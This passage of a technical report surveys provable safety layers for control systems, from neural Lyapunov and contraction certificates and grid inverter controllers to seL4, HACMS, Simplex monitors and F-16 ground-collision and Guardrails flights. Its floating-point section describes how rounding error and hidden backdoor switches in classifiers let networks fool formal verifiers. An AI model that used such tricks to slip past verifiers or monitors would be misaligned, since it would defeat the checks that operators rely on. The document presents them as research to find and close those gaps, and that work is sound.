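Most of these methods assume that engineers know the plant's equations exactly. *Learning neural controllers* relaxes this assumption a little by calculating the equations' coefficients from measurements, but it still needs a list of the terms that might appear in them. For an iron ball held in the air by a magnet, 50 simulated measurements were enough. dReal then checked a region extending 1.5 millimetres either side of a 7-millimetre air gap. The paper verified only two systems, each with three state variables.

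With perfect data, the calculation recovers the true coefficients. If the measurements contain errors of limited size, many sets of coefficients could fit the data. The paper derives a stricter condition which ensures that a single V falls for every model that fits. Larger errors make this condition harder to meet. The condition also gives no guarantee if an important term, such as friction, is missing from the list.

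Retraining creates another difficulty, since even a small update requires a new check of the third condition. The check takes seconds for a pendulum but 58 hours for a quadrotor, so a team that updated its quadrotor controller every day would struggle to keep up.

### Contraction: a certificate for moving targets

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one resting point, but a drone usually has to follow a route. Contraction certificates suit this task better. They prove that any two paths of the controlled system move closer together at an exponential rate, so if one of them is the planned route, the drone converges to it.

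Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained such a controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. One network produces the commands. Another learns a metric, which is a way of measuring the distance between states that can vary from place to place. The certified region is large compared with the Lyapunov examples:

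- positions up to 10 metres from the centre along each axis;
- speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis;
- roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees;
- thrust between two-thirds and four-thirds of the drone's weight.

Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and also produced the proof. Training minimises a loss that includes the verifier's bound, so when the loss reaches zero, the contraction condition holds throughout the region. A team that retrained the network this way would get a new proof each time.

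The condition concerns a ten-by-ten matrix whose entries can each vary within an interval. Checking every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or more than 10³⁰. An older theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which helped make the check practical.

The other improvement came from rewriting the condition. A bound-propagation program treats a quantity that appears twice in a formula as two unrelated quantities, so the range it calculates is too wide. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which an expression must be no greater than zero. The calculated range for the usual form of the expression is −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove this. Combining terms earlier narrows the range to −5 to 0, which proves that the expression never exceeds zero.

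The guarantee is weaker than the size of the region suggests. The proved rate is 0.1 per second, so the distance between two paths, measured in the learned metric, halves about every seven seconds. The limits placed on the metric would allow the ordinary distance to grow up to sevenfold at first, and it could take 20 seconds before the drone was certain to be closer to its route than when it started.

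The proof also applies only while the drone stays inside the region, and it does not guarantee that the drone will stay there. An engineer has to show separately that the planned route keeps far enough from the edges. In simulation, some paths left the region and came back. The method also does not limit the commands, so it could rely on thrust changing faster than the motors allow. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems for future work.

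### Grid controllers that are stable by structure

Power grids allow a different kind of proof. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 or 60 hertz. If a power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. Batteries and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can change their power output almost at once. The traditional rule, linear droop, changes the output in proportion to the frequency deviation. A neural network could learn a better response, but a poor response might destabilise the grid.

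Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, found a simple restriction that rules this out. Let ω be the deviation of a generator's frequency from its normal value. The standard model for each generator is

M · dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − (power flowing out along the lines).

M is the generator's inertia, p is its mechanical power minus local demand, and D is a positive constant for natural damping. The function u(ω) is the response to be learned, and it gives the power that the local inverter takes out of the grid. It is positive when the frequency is high and negative when the frequency is low, which means the inverter then supplies extra power.

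Suppose first that supply and demand balance, so that the grid comes to rest at ω = 0. For V, take the kinetic energy of the generators, ½Mω² for each, plus a potential energy that depends on the angles between them. This works like the energy of weights connected by springs. As the generators swing, energy passes between the two forms, and the terms for line flows and constant power cancel when V is differentiated. What remains for each generator is

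−ω(Dω + u(ω)).

If u has the same sign as ω, this expression is never positive, so V cannot rise. The expression is zero whenever every ω is zero, so V can momentarily stop falling while the angles are still wrong. But wrong angles leave some generator with unbalanced power, so its speed starts to change and V falls again.

### Why the response must rise throughout

Having the right sign is not enough once supply and demand differ. Inverters that respond only to frequency do not bring it back to normal. They stop the change, and the grid settles at a new deviation ω*, where damping and the inverters together absorb the imbalance. V must now be zero at ω*, and each generator's contribution becomes

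−(ω − ω*) · [D(ω − ω*) + u(ω) − u(ω*)].

This is negative or zero if u(ω) is at least u(ω*) whenever ω is above ω*, and at most u(ω*) whenever ω is below it. Nobody knows in advance which power station or customer will drop out, so ω* could take almost any value. The condition holds for every ω* only if u never decreases as ω increases.

An inverter response u that always has the right sign can still create an unstable equilibrium, as in this example of a single generator with D = 1, in scaled units. Suppose u rises from 0 to 3 as ω goes from 0 to 1, falls to 1 at ω = 2, and then rises again with a slope of 1. A large customer disconnects, leaving a surplus of 3.5. At ω = 1.5, damping absorbs 1.5 and the inverter absorbs 2, so the generator could rest there. But if a small disturbance raises ω to 1.6, the inverter absorbs only 1.8 and the total drops to 3.4. The remaining surplus speeds the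 generator up until it settles at ω = 2.25.

Strictly, u could fall slightly without harm, as long as it fell more slowly than Dω rose. Cui, Jiang and Zhang do not rely on this, which is prudent because D is often small and uncertain.

The restriction is built into the network. For positive ω, the response is a chain of straight segments, and each neuron changes the slope at one point. Training can move these points and change the slopes, but the formula keeps every slope from becoming negative. Slopes of 2, 1 and 4 would be acceptable, for example, but 2, −1 and 4 would not. The same holds for negative ω. Where an inverter reaches its power limit, the response becomes flat, which is still allowed.

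The proof therefore holds for every network that training can produce, so an operator can retrain as often as necessary. It also doesn't require knowing the values of M and D or the strength of the lines, as long as the equations have the right form. Each inverter uses only its own frequency measurement, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a communications network.

### Results and limits of the grid method

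Cui, Jiang and Zhang tested their controllers in simulation on the New England test system, a standard model with 10 generators and 39 connection points. The learned responses outperformed the best linear droop and other learning methods. The system has 19 state variables (ten frequencies and nine relative angles), nearly twice as many as the largest system above that a verifier certified. The same argument would work for a hundred generators, because each one's contribution is negative or zero by itself.

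The main weakness is the simplicity of the model, which assumes that the lines lose no power, voltages stay constant and inverters respond immediately. A delay would break the argument, since u would then depend on an earlier frequency, which might have had the opposite sign. The proof is also local, because the potential energy has the right shape only while the angles between connected generators stay below 90 degrees, and a severe fault can push the angles past that limit.

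Jiang, Cui, Zhang and Cortés (2022) later extended the idea in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* by adding integral control, which responds to the accumulated deviation and so brings the frequency back to its normal value. They also proved stability and tested their method on the same New England model.

*Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (Cui, Jiang, Zhang and Shi, 2023) applied a similar restriction to a wider class of systems with a property called passivity. Roughly, a passive system cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. In the paper's simulations of power and traffic networks, neural network controllers without the restriction became unstable. Many machines, such as a drone balancing on its rotors, are not passive in this sense, so engineers still need a verifier or a filter for them.

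## How can a proved layer still fail?

A proof about a filter or a neural controller holds only if its assumptions are true. The engineers must have written the right requirement, and the sensors must report the true state. The software around the proved component and the computer's arithmetic must also behave as assumed. Accidents and experiments have shown that any of these assumptions can be false. One response is to prove the operating system correct as well, and to isolate the critical code from the other software on the machine.

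### A missing requirement and a faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's large engines had changed how it handled at a steep angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS contained no AI, and nobody had formally verified it, but like a safety filter, it could act against the pilots' commands based on a measurement.

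The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the sensor in use jumped to about 75 degrees while the other showed 15. Both times MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

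MCAS did what its designers had specified. If engineers had tried to prove that it lowers the nose whenever the sensor reading passes the threshold, they would have succeeded. A better specification could have exposed the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a standard requirement for civil aircraft that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. If the specification had included that requirement and the model had included sensor faults, the proof would have failed, and the engineers would have learned why.

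MCAS also shows that a protective function can itself be a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about a fire suppression system, which engineers add to address one hazard and must then check for new ones. A filter needs this check more than most components because its purpose is to overrule whoever is in control. The car in the earlier example only brakes unnecessarily if it wrongly measures the wall as close, but an aircraft that wrongly measures a stall goes into a dive.

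Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so this works only because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. A machine that always depends on its filter needs at least one more sensor, or some other way to tell which reading is wrong.

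The model of the plant is another assumption about the outside world. The F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their filter overshot a limit in flight, as the next section describes.

### Unverified code around a verified core

Even when the requirement is right and the sensors work, a proved program depends on other software to deliver its data and carry out its commands. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent, which is hard to program correctly.

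The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols. They found 16 bugs, none in a verified protocol.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
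| Specifications | 2 | A check tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In one case, the function that crashed had been generated from verified code. It built a list of the updates that a recovering server had missed, and it ran out of memory when there were more than 500,000. The proof covered the function's output but not the memory it needed.

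A filter could fail in the same ways. It might receive half a sensor message, or run out of memory during an emergency that generates unusually many alarms. If it then stops, the machine loses its protection and may receive no commands at all, so engineers also have to decide what the actuators should do in that case.

Deliberately breaking a program is an easy way to find out what its proof covers, as one of the specification bugs shows. IronFleet's servers recognised duplicate requests and ignored them, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had proved. An engineer could, for example, reverse the sign of a filter's braking command and check that the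 proof fails.

The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. But the study is good evidence about where to look for bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, while the study found none in these three, which suggests that verification worked on the parts it covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in the code connecting its verified parts to the rest of the system. In the three systems, this connecting code was usually a few hundred lines, short enough to test thoroughly, and the researchers' own testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

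### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

The stability proofs in earlier sections use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. The same calculation gives 1 in the 64-bit format. It also gives 1 in the 32-bit format if the subtraction is done first, so the order of operations matters too.

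Ordinary rounding does little harm if a proof has some margin. Suppose an engineer has proved that the Lyapunov function V falls by at least 10% at every step, and that rounding can raise its next value by at most δ. The next value is then at most 0.9V + δ, which is less than V when V is greater than 10δ. If δ is one millionth, V still falls until it is about 0.00001. Many proofs already fail to show convergence in a region around the resting point, and rounding enlarges that region only slightly.

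Rounding error is more dangerous when someone looks for a case with no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a program that proves that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove this, then searched within that distance for an image that the network classified differently because of rounding.

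Jia and Rinard tried this with 64 images and five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Successes ranged from 8 of the 64 images with one method to 32 with another. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, did not certify the borderline images, but Jia and Rinard then made it produce a wrong result too, using a network they had built for the purpose.

### Networks that change once installed

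Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker who designs the network can do much more. They hid a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. One version of the switch is a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above, so its output depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. In the format the attacker chose, the switch activates a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One such network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

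Other switches detected the order in which the computer added numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once. One network scored 0.11% when a graphics processor processed the images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, whose method is part of the α,β-CROWN program researchers use to check neural controllers. Every verifier missed the switch for number format and the hardest of the switches for order, though that order switch never activated in any of the environments tested. The verifiers' bounds were correct for the network as defined with real numbers, but the computer runs a different function. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the difference arises on the machine that runs the network.

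This attack requires control over the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three ordinarily trained image classifiers and found no certified test images that rounding could make them misclassify after a change of the usual permitted size. Murray then added large numbers inside each network that cancel in exact arithmetic, and found 24, 204 and 370 such images in the three networks, although their accuracy on the test images had barely changed.

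Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an organisation that trains its own controller, but a serious one for an army that verifies a network bought from a supplier it does not fully trust. A filter is much less exposed than a verified network, because its proof covers any command a backdoor could produce. The filter's calculations also involve rounding, but they are short enough for engineers to bound the error. For the car at 50 metres, 32-bit arithmetic changes the calculated stopping gap by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

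Researchers are starting to include rounding in their proofs. Murray's certifier adds a bound on rounding error to its check, and it rejected all the false certificates found in these experiments. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a framework for the proof checker Lean. The framework models computer arithmetic explicitly and can check the Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller.

There is still no universal standard for what counts as a correct answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's earlier allowance for rounding could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but concede that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

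### Proving the operating system: seL4

A filter usually shares a computer with other programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which program may use which part of the memory and when. A bug in the kernel could let a fault or an intruder in the camera software overwrite the filter's limits, and the proof about the filter would then no longer apply.

seL4 is a kernel small enough to prove correct. Its developers in Australia completed the main proof in 2009, and Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described it that year in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. They proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as an abstract specification prescribes. It follows that the kernel never crashes, and that an attacker cannot exploit common programming errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured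 system, a program cannot change or read another program's data without permission.

The 2009 proof assumed that several things were correct:

- the hardware, including its memory protection;
- the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions;
- about 600 lines of assembly code, and the code that starts the kernel;
- the kernel's management of caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data.

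Researchers later removed the compiler from this list for some processors by checking the machine instructions directly. The proofs apply only to particular processors and configurations, so developers have to check that their chip is covered. The proofs also do not establish how long the kernel takes to respond, which matters for a controller because a late command can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Device drivers and the filter run outside the kernel and need their own evidence.

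The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. That is roughly half a working day per line of C code. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof revealed 144 defects in code where testing and earlier use had found 16. These figures are a poor guide to how much work a proof takes today, since Murray, for example, wrote machine-checked proofs with the help of AI.

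### Attacking a helicopter in flight: HACMS

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which started in 2012. The aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional attackers tried to break into the vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt the software. Before the rebuild, they took control of the quadcopter.

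The engineers put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and handles equipment such as the camera. They divided the computer's software into partitions that could communicate only through channels the engineers had defined. Unverified software ran under Linux in its own partition.

The red team had several weeks, knowledge of the design and full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. Most real attackers would have to break in first. The team could crash the software in that partition but could not get out of it, so it never reached the critical mission software or the flight controls.

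*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a later demonstration. In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

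The red team's failure is stronger evidence than most failed attacks because the attackers started inside the system and the seL4 proof explains why they could not leave their partition. However, HACMS did not test the other assumptions. The red team's task was to break out of a partition, and the partitions would not have protected against a false sensor reading or a mistake in the flight-control design.

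### A neural controller and its monitor on one chip

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) apply the same separation to a neural controller, which HACMS did not involve. They use a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and divides the chip's processor cores, memory and devices between them. One domain runs Linux and the neural network, which they treat as untrustworthy. The other reads the sensors, runs the monitor and the backup controller, and sends commands to the motors. The network can only submit suggestions through a shared area of memory.

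The first test was a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, with a new command every 4 milliseconds. The monitor uses a Lyapunov function, scaled so that a value of 1 marks the edge of the region from which the backup controller can recover. The monitor switches to the backup when the value reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. It also switches to the backup if the network's command does not arrive in time. This timeout matters because the round trip to the network took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, leaving as little as 24 microseconds to spare.

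The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor, where the monitor reduced the permitted speed near walls and obstacles. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers also simulated an outside attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the monitor reduced those commands near the walls. They acknowledge that this was not a proper cyber-attack. It was far milder than the HACMS red team's attack, since nobody tried to break out of the network's domain.

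The separation worked in these tests, but the guarantee is incomplete. The pendulum's monitor would have to predict the next state to be certain of catching a bad command in time, and Nesti and colleagues omitted this step because the timing was tight. They checked the edge of the recovery region by simulating sample points, with the model's parameters varied by 5%, and note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. They do not consider sensor faults or present a proof that the hypervisor isolates the two domains. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

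### Which gaps a verified platform closes

A verified kernel prevents other software from corrupting or taking over the filter. It helps with some other failures and has no effect on the rest.

| Failure | Effect of a verified, isolated platform | What else engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Other software corrupts the filter | Prevents it, if the hardware and configuration are correct | Checks of both |
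| A bug in the code that connects the filter to sensors and actuators | Can stop the damage from spreading | Tests or proofs of that code |
| Rounding differs from the proof | Lets engineers fix the filter's computing environment | A bound on the rounding error |
| The filter responds too late | Depends on whether the platform guarantees timing | Worst-case timing analysis |
| A sensor gives a false reading | None | Independent sensors and a plan for when they disagree |
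| The model of the plant is wrong | None | Measurements and a safety margin |
| The requirement omits a hazard | None | Hazard analysis and validation |

Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could give a reliable answer despite rounding if it followed the installed system's exact order of operations, number format and rounding rules. Engineers can hold these constant for a small filter in its own partition, but this is much harder for a large network on a graphics processor, where the order of operations can vary from run to run.

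Isolation must also cover the devices, so that the untrusted domain cannot bypass the filter or alter its sensor data. Nesti and colleagues found this the laborious part on the rover, because the laser scanner, camera, motors and internet connection all needed ports on the same board. They had to divide the ports between the two domains, which complicated design and testing.

The last three failures in the table occur outside the computer, and the 737 MAX accidents were of this kind. If MCAS had run on seL4, the kernel would have protected its code and data from every other program on the aircraft, but MCAS would still have acted on the false sensor reading.

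## What has happened where such layers were flown or installed?

Since 2014, software on US Air Force F-16s has taken control from human pilots who were about to hit the ground. In 2024, a test team flew a filter with a mathematical safety proof on a modified F-16, where it also supervised a human pilot. Railways have used mathematically proved software for longer, around conventional driving programs. A few companies have put protective layers around AI in continuous operation, but they have published test and operating results, not proofs.

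### How the F-16 predicts a crash

A pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unconscious can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent such accidents.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from an onboard elevation database. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that an autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. This is a Simplex filter, with the pilot as the primary controller and the automatic pull-up as the backup.

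How late the recovery can start depends on the aircraft's speed and attitude. By a rough calculation, an upright F-16 diving at 60 degrees at a constant 250 m/s (about 490 knots) loses about 750 m of height in a 5-g pull to level flight. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright first, it loses another 430 m. The height lost in the pull grows with the square of the speed, so at 350 m/s it would be about 1,470 m. The system has to predict the aircraft's path because a single warning altitude would be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others.

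A fighter needs only one recovery manoeuvre because it has a powerful engine for its weight and climbs well. Transport and light aircraft climb less well but can usually turn tightly. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, so it includes at least three options: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The monitor must choose between them as well as decide when to act.

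### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The same project ranks three requirements, and says that the F-16 system uses the same order:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot confirm that its attitude readings are correct, for example, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. It stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

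The system's purpose comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and then it can't protect them. An unnecessary pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was in no danger. Fabara reports that engineers designed Auto GCAS not to intervene during low-level flight and strafing runs, in which pilots deliberately dive towards the ground. The pilot can also end a recovery at any time.

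Unlike the filters in the invariance theorem, Auto GCAS does not intervene when it detects that its data may be unreliable, and pilots can override it. Even a proof that its prediction software is correct would therefore not show that an F-16 fitted with it never hits the ground. These two features also give the aircraft some protection against the kind of failure behind the two 737 MAX crashes.

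### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a trainee from an allied air force was practising combat manoeuvres in an F-16 over Arizona when he passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. His instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed him three times to recover. A recorded voice in the cockpit said "altitude, altitude" as he approached 11,000 feet.

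Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up at about the time of the third radio call. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, saw the ground coming and started to pull up. The system had acted by then. Nobody can know whether he would have pulled up in time without it, but the warnings had failed because he was unconscious and could not respond to them. This is the main argument for a layer that takes control instead of raising an alarm.

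### From research to service

Auto GCAS took nearly three decades to develop. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* dates the related flight tests on an Air Force F-16D to 2009. Fabara reports that test teams made more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project, and that engineers then adjusted the path prediction, the height margins and the recovery so that the system would protect in more situations and interrupt less often. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 fleet in 2013, according to Thuloweit, but other official accounts date its entry into service to 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the start of the retrofit in September 2014 and reports two rescues within four months. Two other F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, early in the retrofit, in crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent.

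Some fighters still lack Auto GCAS. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* cites US Air Force figures showing it installed on roughly two-thirds of F-16s, nearly all of the service's F-35As and every active F-22. Taiwan's older F-16s went through a major upgrade that did not include it. After one of them disappeared on a night mission in January 2026, Taiwan's air force pressed for faster installation, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. It is not clear that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot, who had reported a computer failure and radioed that he was ejecting.

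### Counting the rescues

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, officially credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to its undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's count is at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

In 2012, Air Force engineers projected that the system would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet. By either count, it has already saved more than 10 people and close to 14 aircraft.

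But every rescue on the list depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and experts do not always agree. EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three rescues of F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from 2020. The counts seem to differ because of differences in the available data and between software versions. In one dive, the system took control of an F-22 at 4,520 feet above the water, when the aircraft was flying at 800 miles per hour with its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the surface.

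Accident rates would be better evidence, since counting crashes requires no such judgement. The FAA VAIL project states that no F-16 crashed in this way for more than eight years after Auto GCAS was installed, but gives no accident records or flying hours. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but this is an estimate, not a result from the fleet. The published counts also leave out unnecessary recoveries, so outsiders cannot check how well the system meets its second requirement.

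### Whether anyone proved the Auto GCAS software

The public accounts of Auto GCAS describe extensive testing but do not mention a mathematical proof of the installed software. The developers may have used formal methods on parts of it without saying so. In 2018, four years after the system entered service, Heidlauf and colleagues published a simplified F-16 model with automatic ground avoidance as a challenge for verification researchers. This suggests that proving the behaviour of the whole aircraft was still a research problem.

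Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Applying the calculation from the section on testing to recoveries instead of hours gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 fails, provided that the tests resembled real emergencies. That failure rate would put a rarely used industrial safety function in SIL 2.

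This may be enough, because Auto GCAS acts only when the aircraft is about to crash, and a recovery that failed once in 560 emergencies would still prevent almost all of the deaths. It is harder to show that the system never pulls up dangerously during the many hours of normal flight, and no number of successful recoveries can establish that. The first two requirements address this risk by keeping the system inactive when in doubt.

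### The Guardrails flights

Guardrails, the blended filter described in the section on safety filters, has a safety proof. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to try out new control software. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. In their earlier test of the method, a quadrotor stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

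The F-16 trial consisted of five flights and 14 test points. In each test, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The filtered command stayed within limits; the measured load went past them by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed up against the ceiling, then down against the floor | The aircraft stayed between them and the pilot always kept some control |
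| A geofence, or virtual wall | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it | The aircraft turned parallel to the wall and stayed inside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Descended towards both at once | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled its nose up; the pilot later took over |
| Geofence, floor and g-limits | Tried repeatedly to break them, in one test for ten minutes | Position and altitude limits held; the load again slightly exceeded its limits |

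Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, meaning that the filter completed every test point, though they acknowledge the small g-violations. The filter kept the pilot inside the altitude and position limits despite sustained attempts to leave them, which is a substantial result for a method known mostly from simulations and small robots. Still, 14 successes can rule out only failure rates above about one in five, so confidence in a lower rate has to come from the proof.

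### What the Guardrails proof covered

The load briefly overshot its limits because the F-16's real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. For the g-limits, Singletary and colleagues simply restricted commands to between 0.2 g and 4 g instead of using the blended filter. Their model assumes that the measured load moves towards the command at a rate proportional to the remaining gap. If it did, the load would slow down as it approached the command and never pass it, so limiting the command would be enough to limit the load.

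Cutting the command off a little earlier or putting a better model of the controls into the filter would be a straightforward remedy. The same mismatch matters more for a limit that keeps the wing from breaking than for one that spares the pilot discomfort.

The model also treats the aircraft as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing, and it leaves out wind. An aircraft flying towards the wall at 200 m/s and turning away at a bank of 60 degrees needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to the wall. In that time, a steady wind of 20 m/s towards the wall would carry it 370 m further than the model predicts. The filter keeps recalculating from the measured position, which can reduce some of the error, but the proof does not cover it.

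The model also omits changes in airspeed, because Guardrails did not control airspeed. Some of the tests involved rapid losses of speed. An aircraft that slows down too much stalls, and the filter had no limit to prevent that, though the pilot in this trial could take over. Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack in future.

Singletary and colleagues justify the simple model by citing research in which barrier functions based on much cruder models kept drones and walking robots safe. They argue that the same theory can give practical assurances for the full aircraft. That is plausible, but the flight paper does not work out the error bound for the F-16. It proves safety for the model and reports tests of the aircraft. Singletary also runs a company, 3Laws, that sells this kind of filter, so an independent trial would make the evidence more convincing.

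In all the tests, the filter supervised a human pilot. The proof would also hold for an AI pilot, but only for the mathematical model of the aircraft. A human testing a limit behaves differently from a neural network, which might switch its commands many times a second or react to the filter in a way that makes the two oscillate. Only a flight with AI at the controls could show how the real aircraft responds to such behaviour.

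### AI pilots on the same aircraft

Before the Guardrails trial, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had already put machine-learning agents in control of the X-62A, starting in December 2022. In September 2023, one of them flew a mock dogfight against a human in an ordinary F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. In April 2024, DARPA reported 21 test flights, over which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

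The main protection was the safety pilots aboard the X-62A, who had a switch to disconnect the AI. DARPA said they did not have to use it during the dogfights. The aircraft also has automatic trips, which return control to the pilots if it exceeds preset limits. These trips resemble a Simplex filter whose backup controller is a person. The published accounts of the programme cite these measures and testing as the basis for its safety, and contain no proof that the aircraft would stay within its limits.

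More AI flights have followed. AIAA (2026) summarises a Defense One report on a test in which AI aboard an experimental fighter evaded a simulated missile. The summary does not mention how the aircraft was kept safe.

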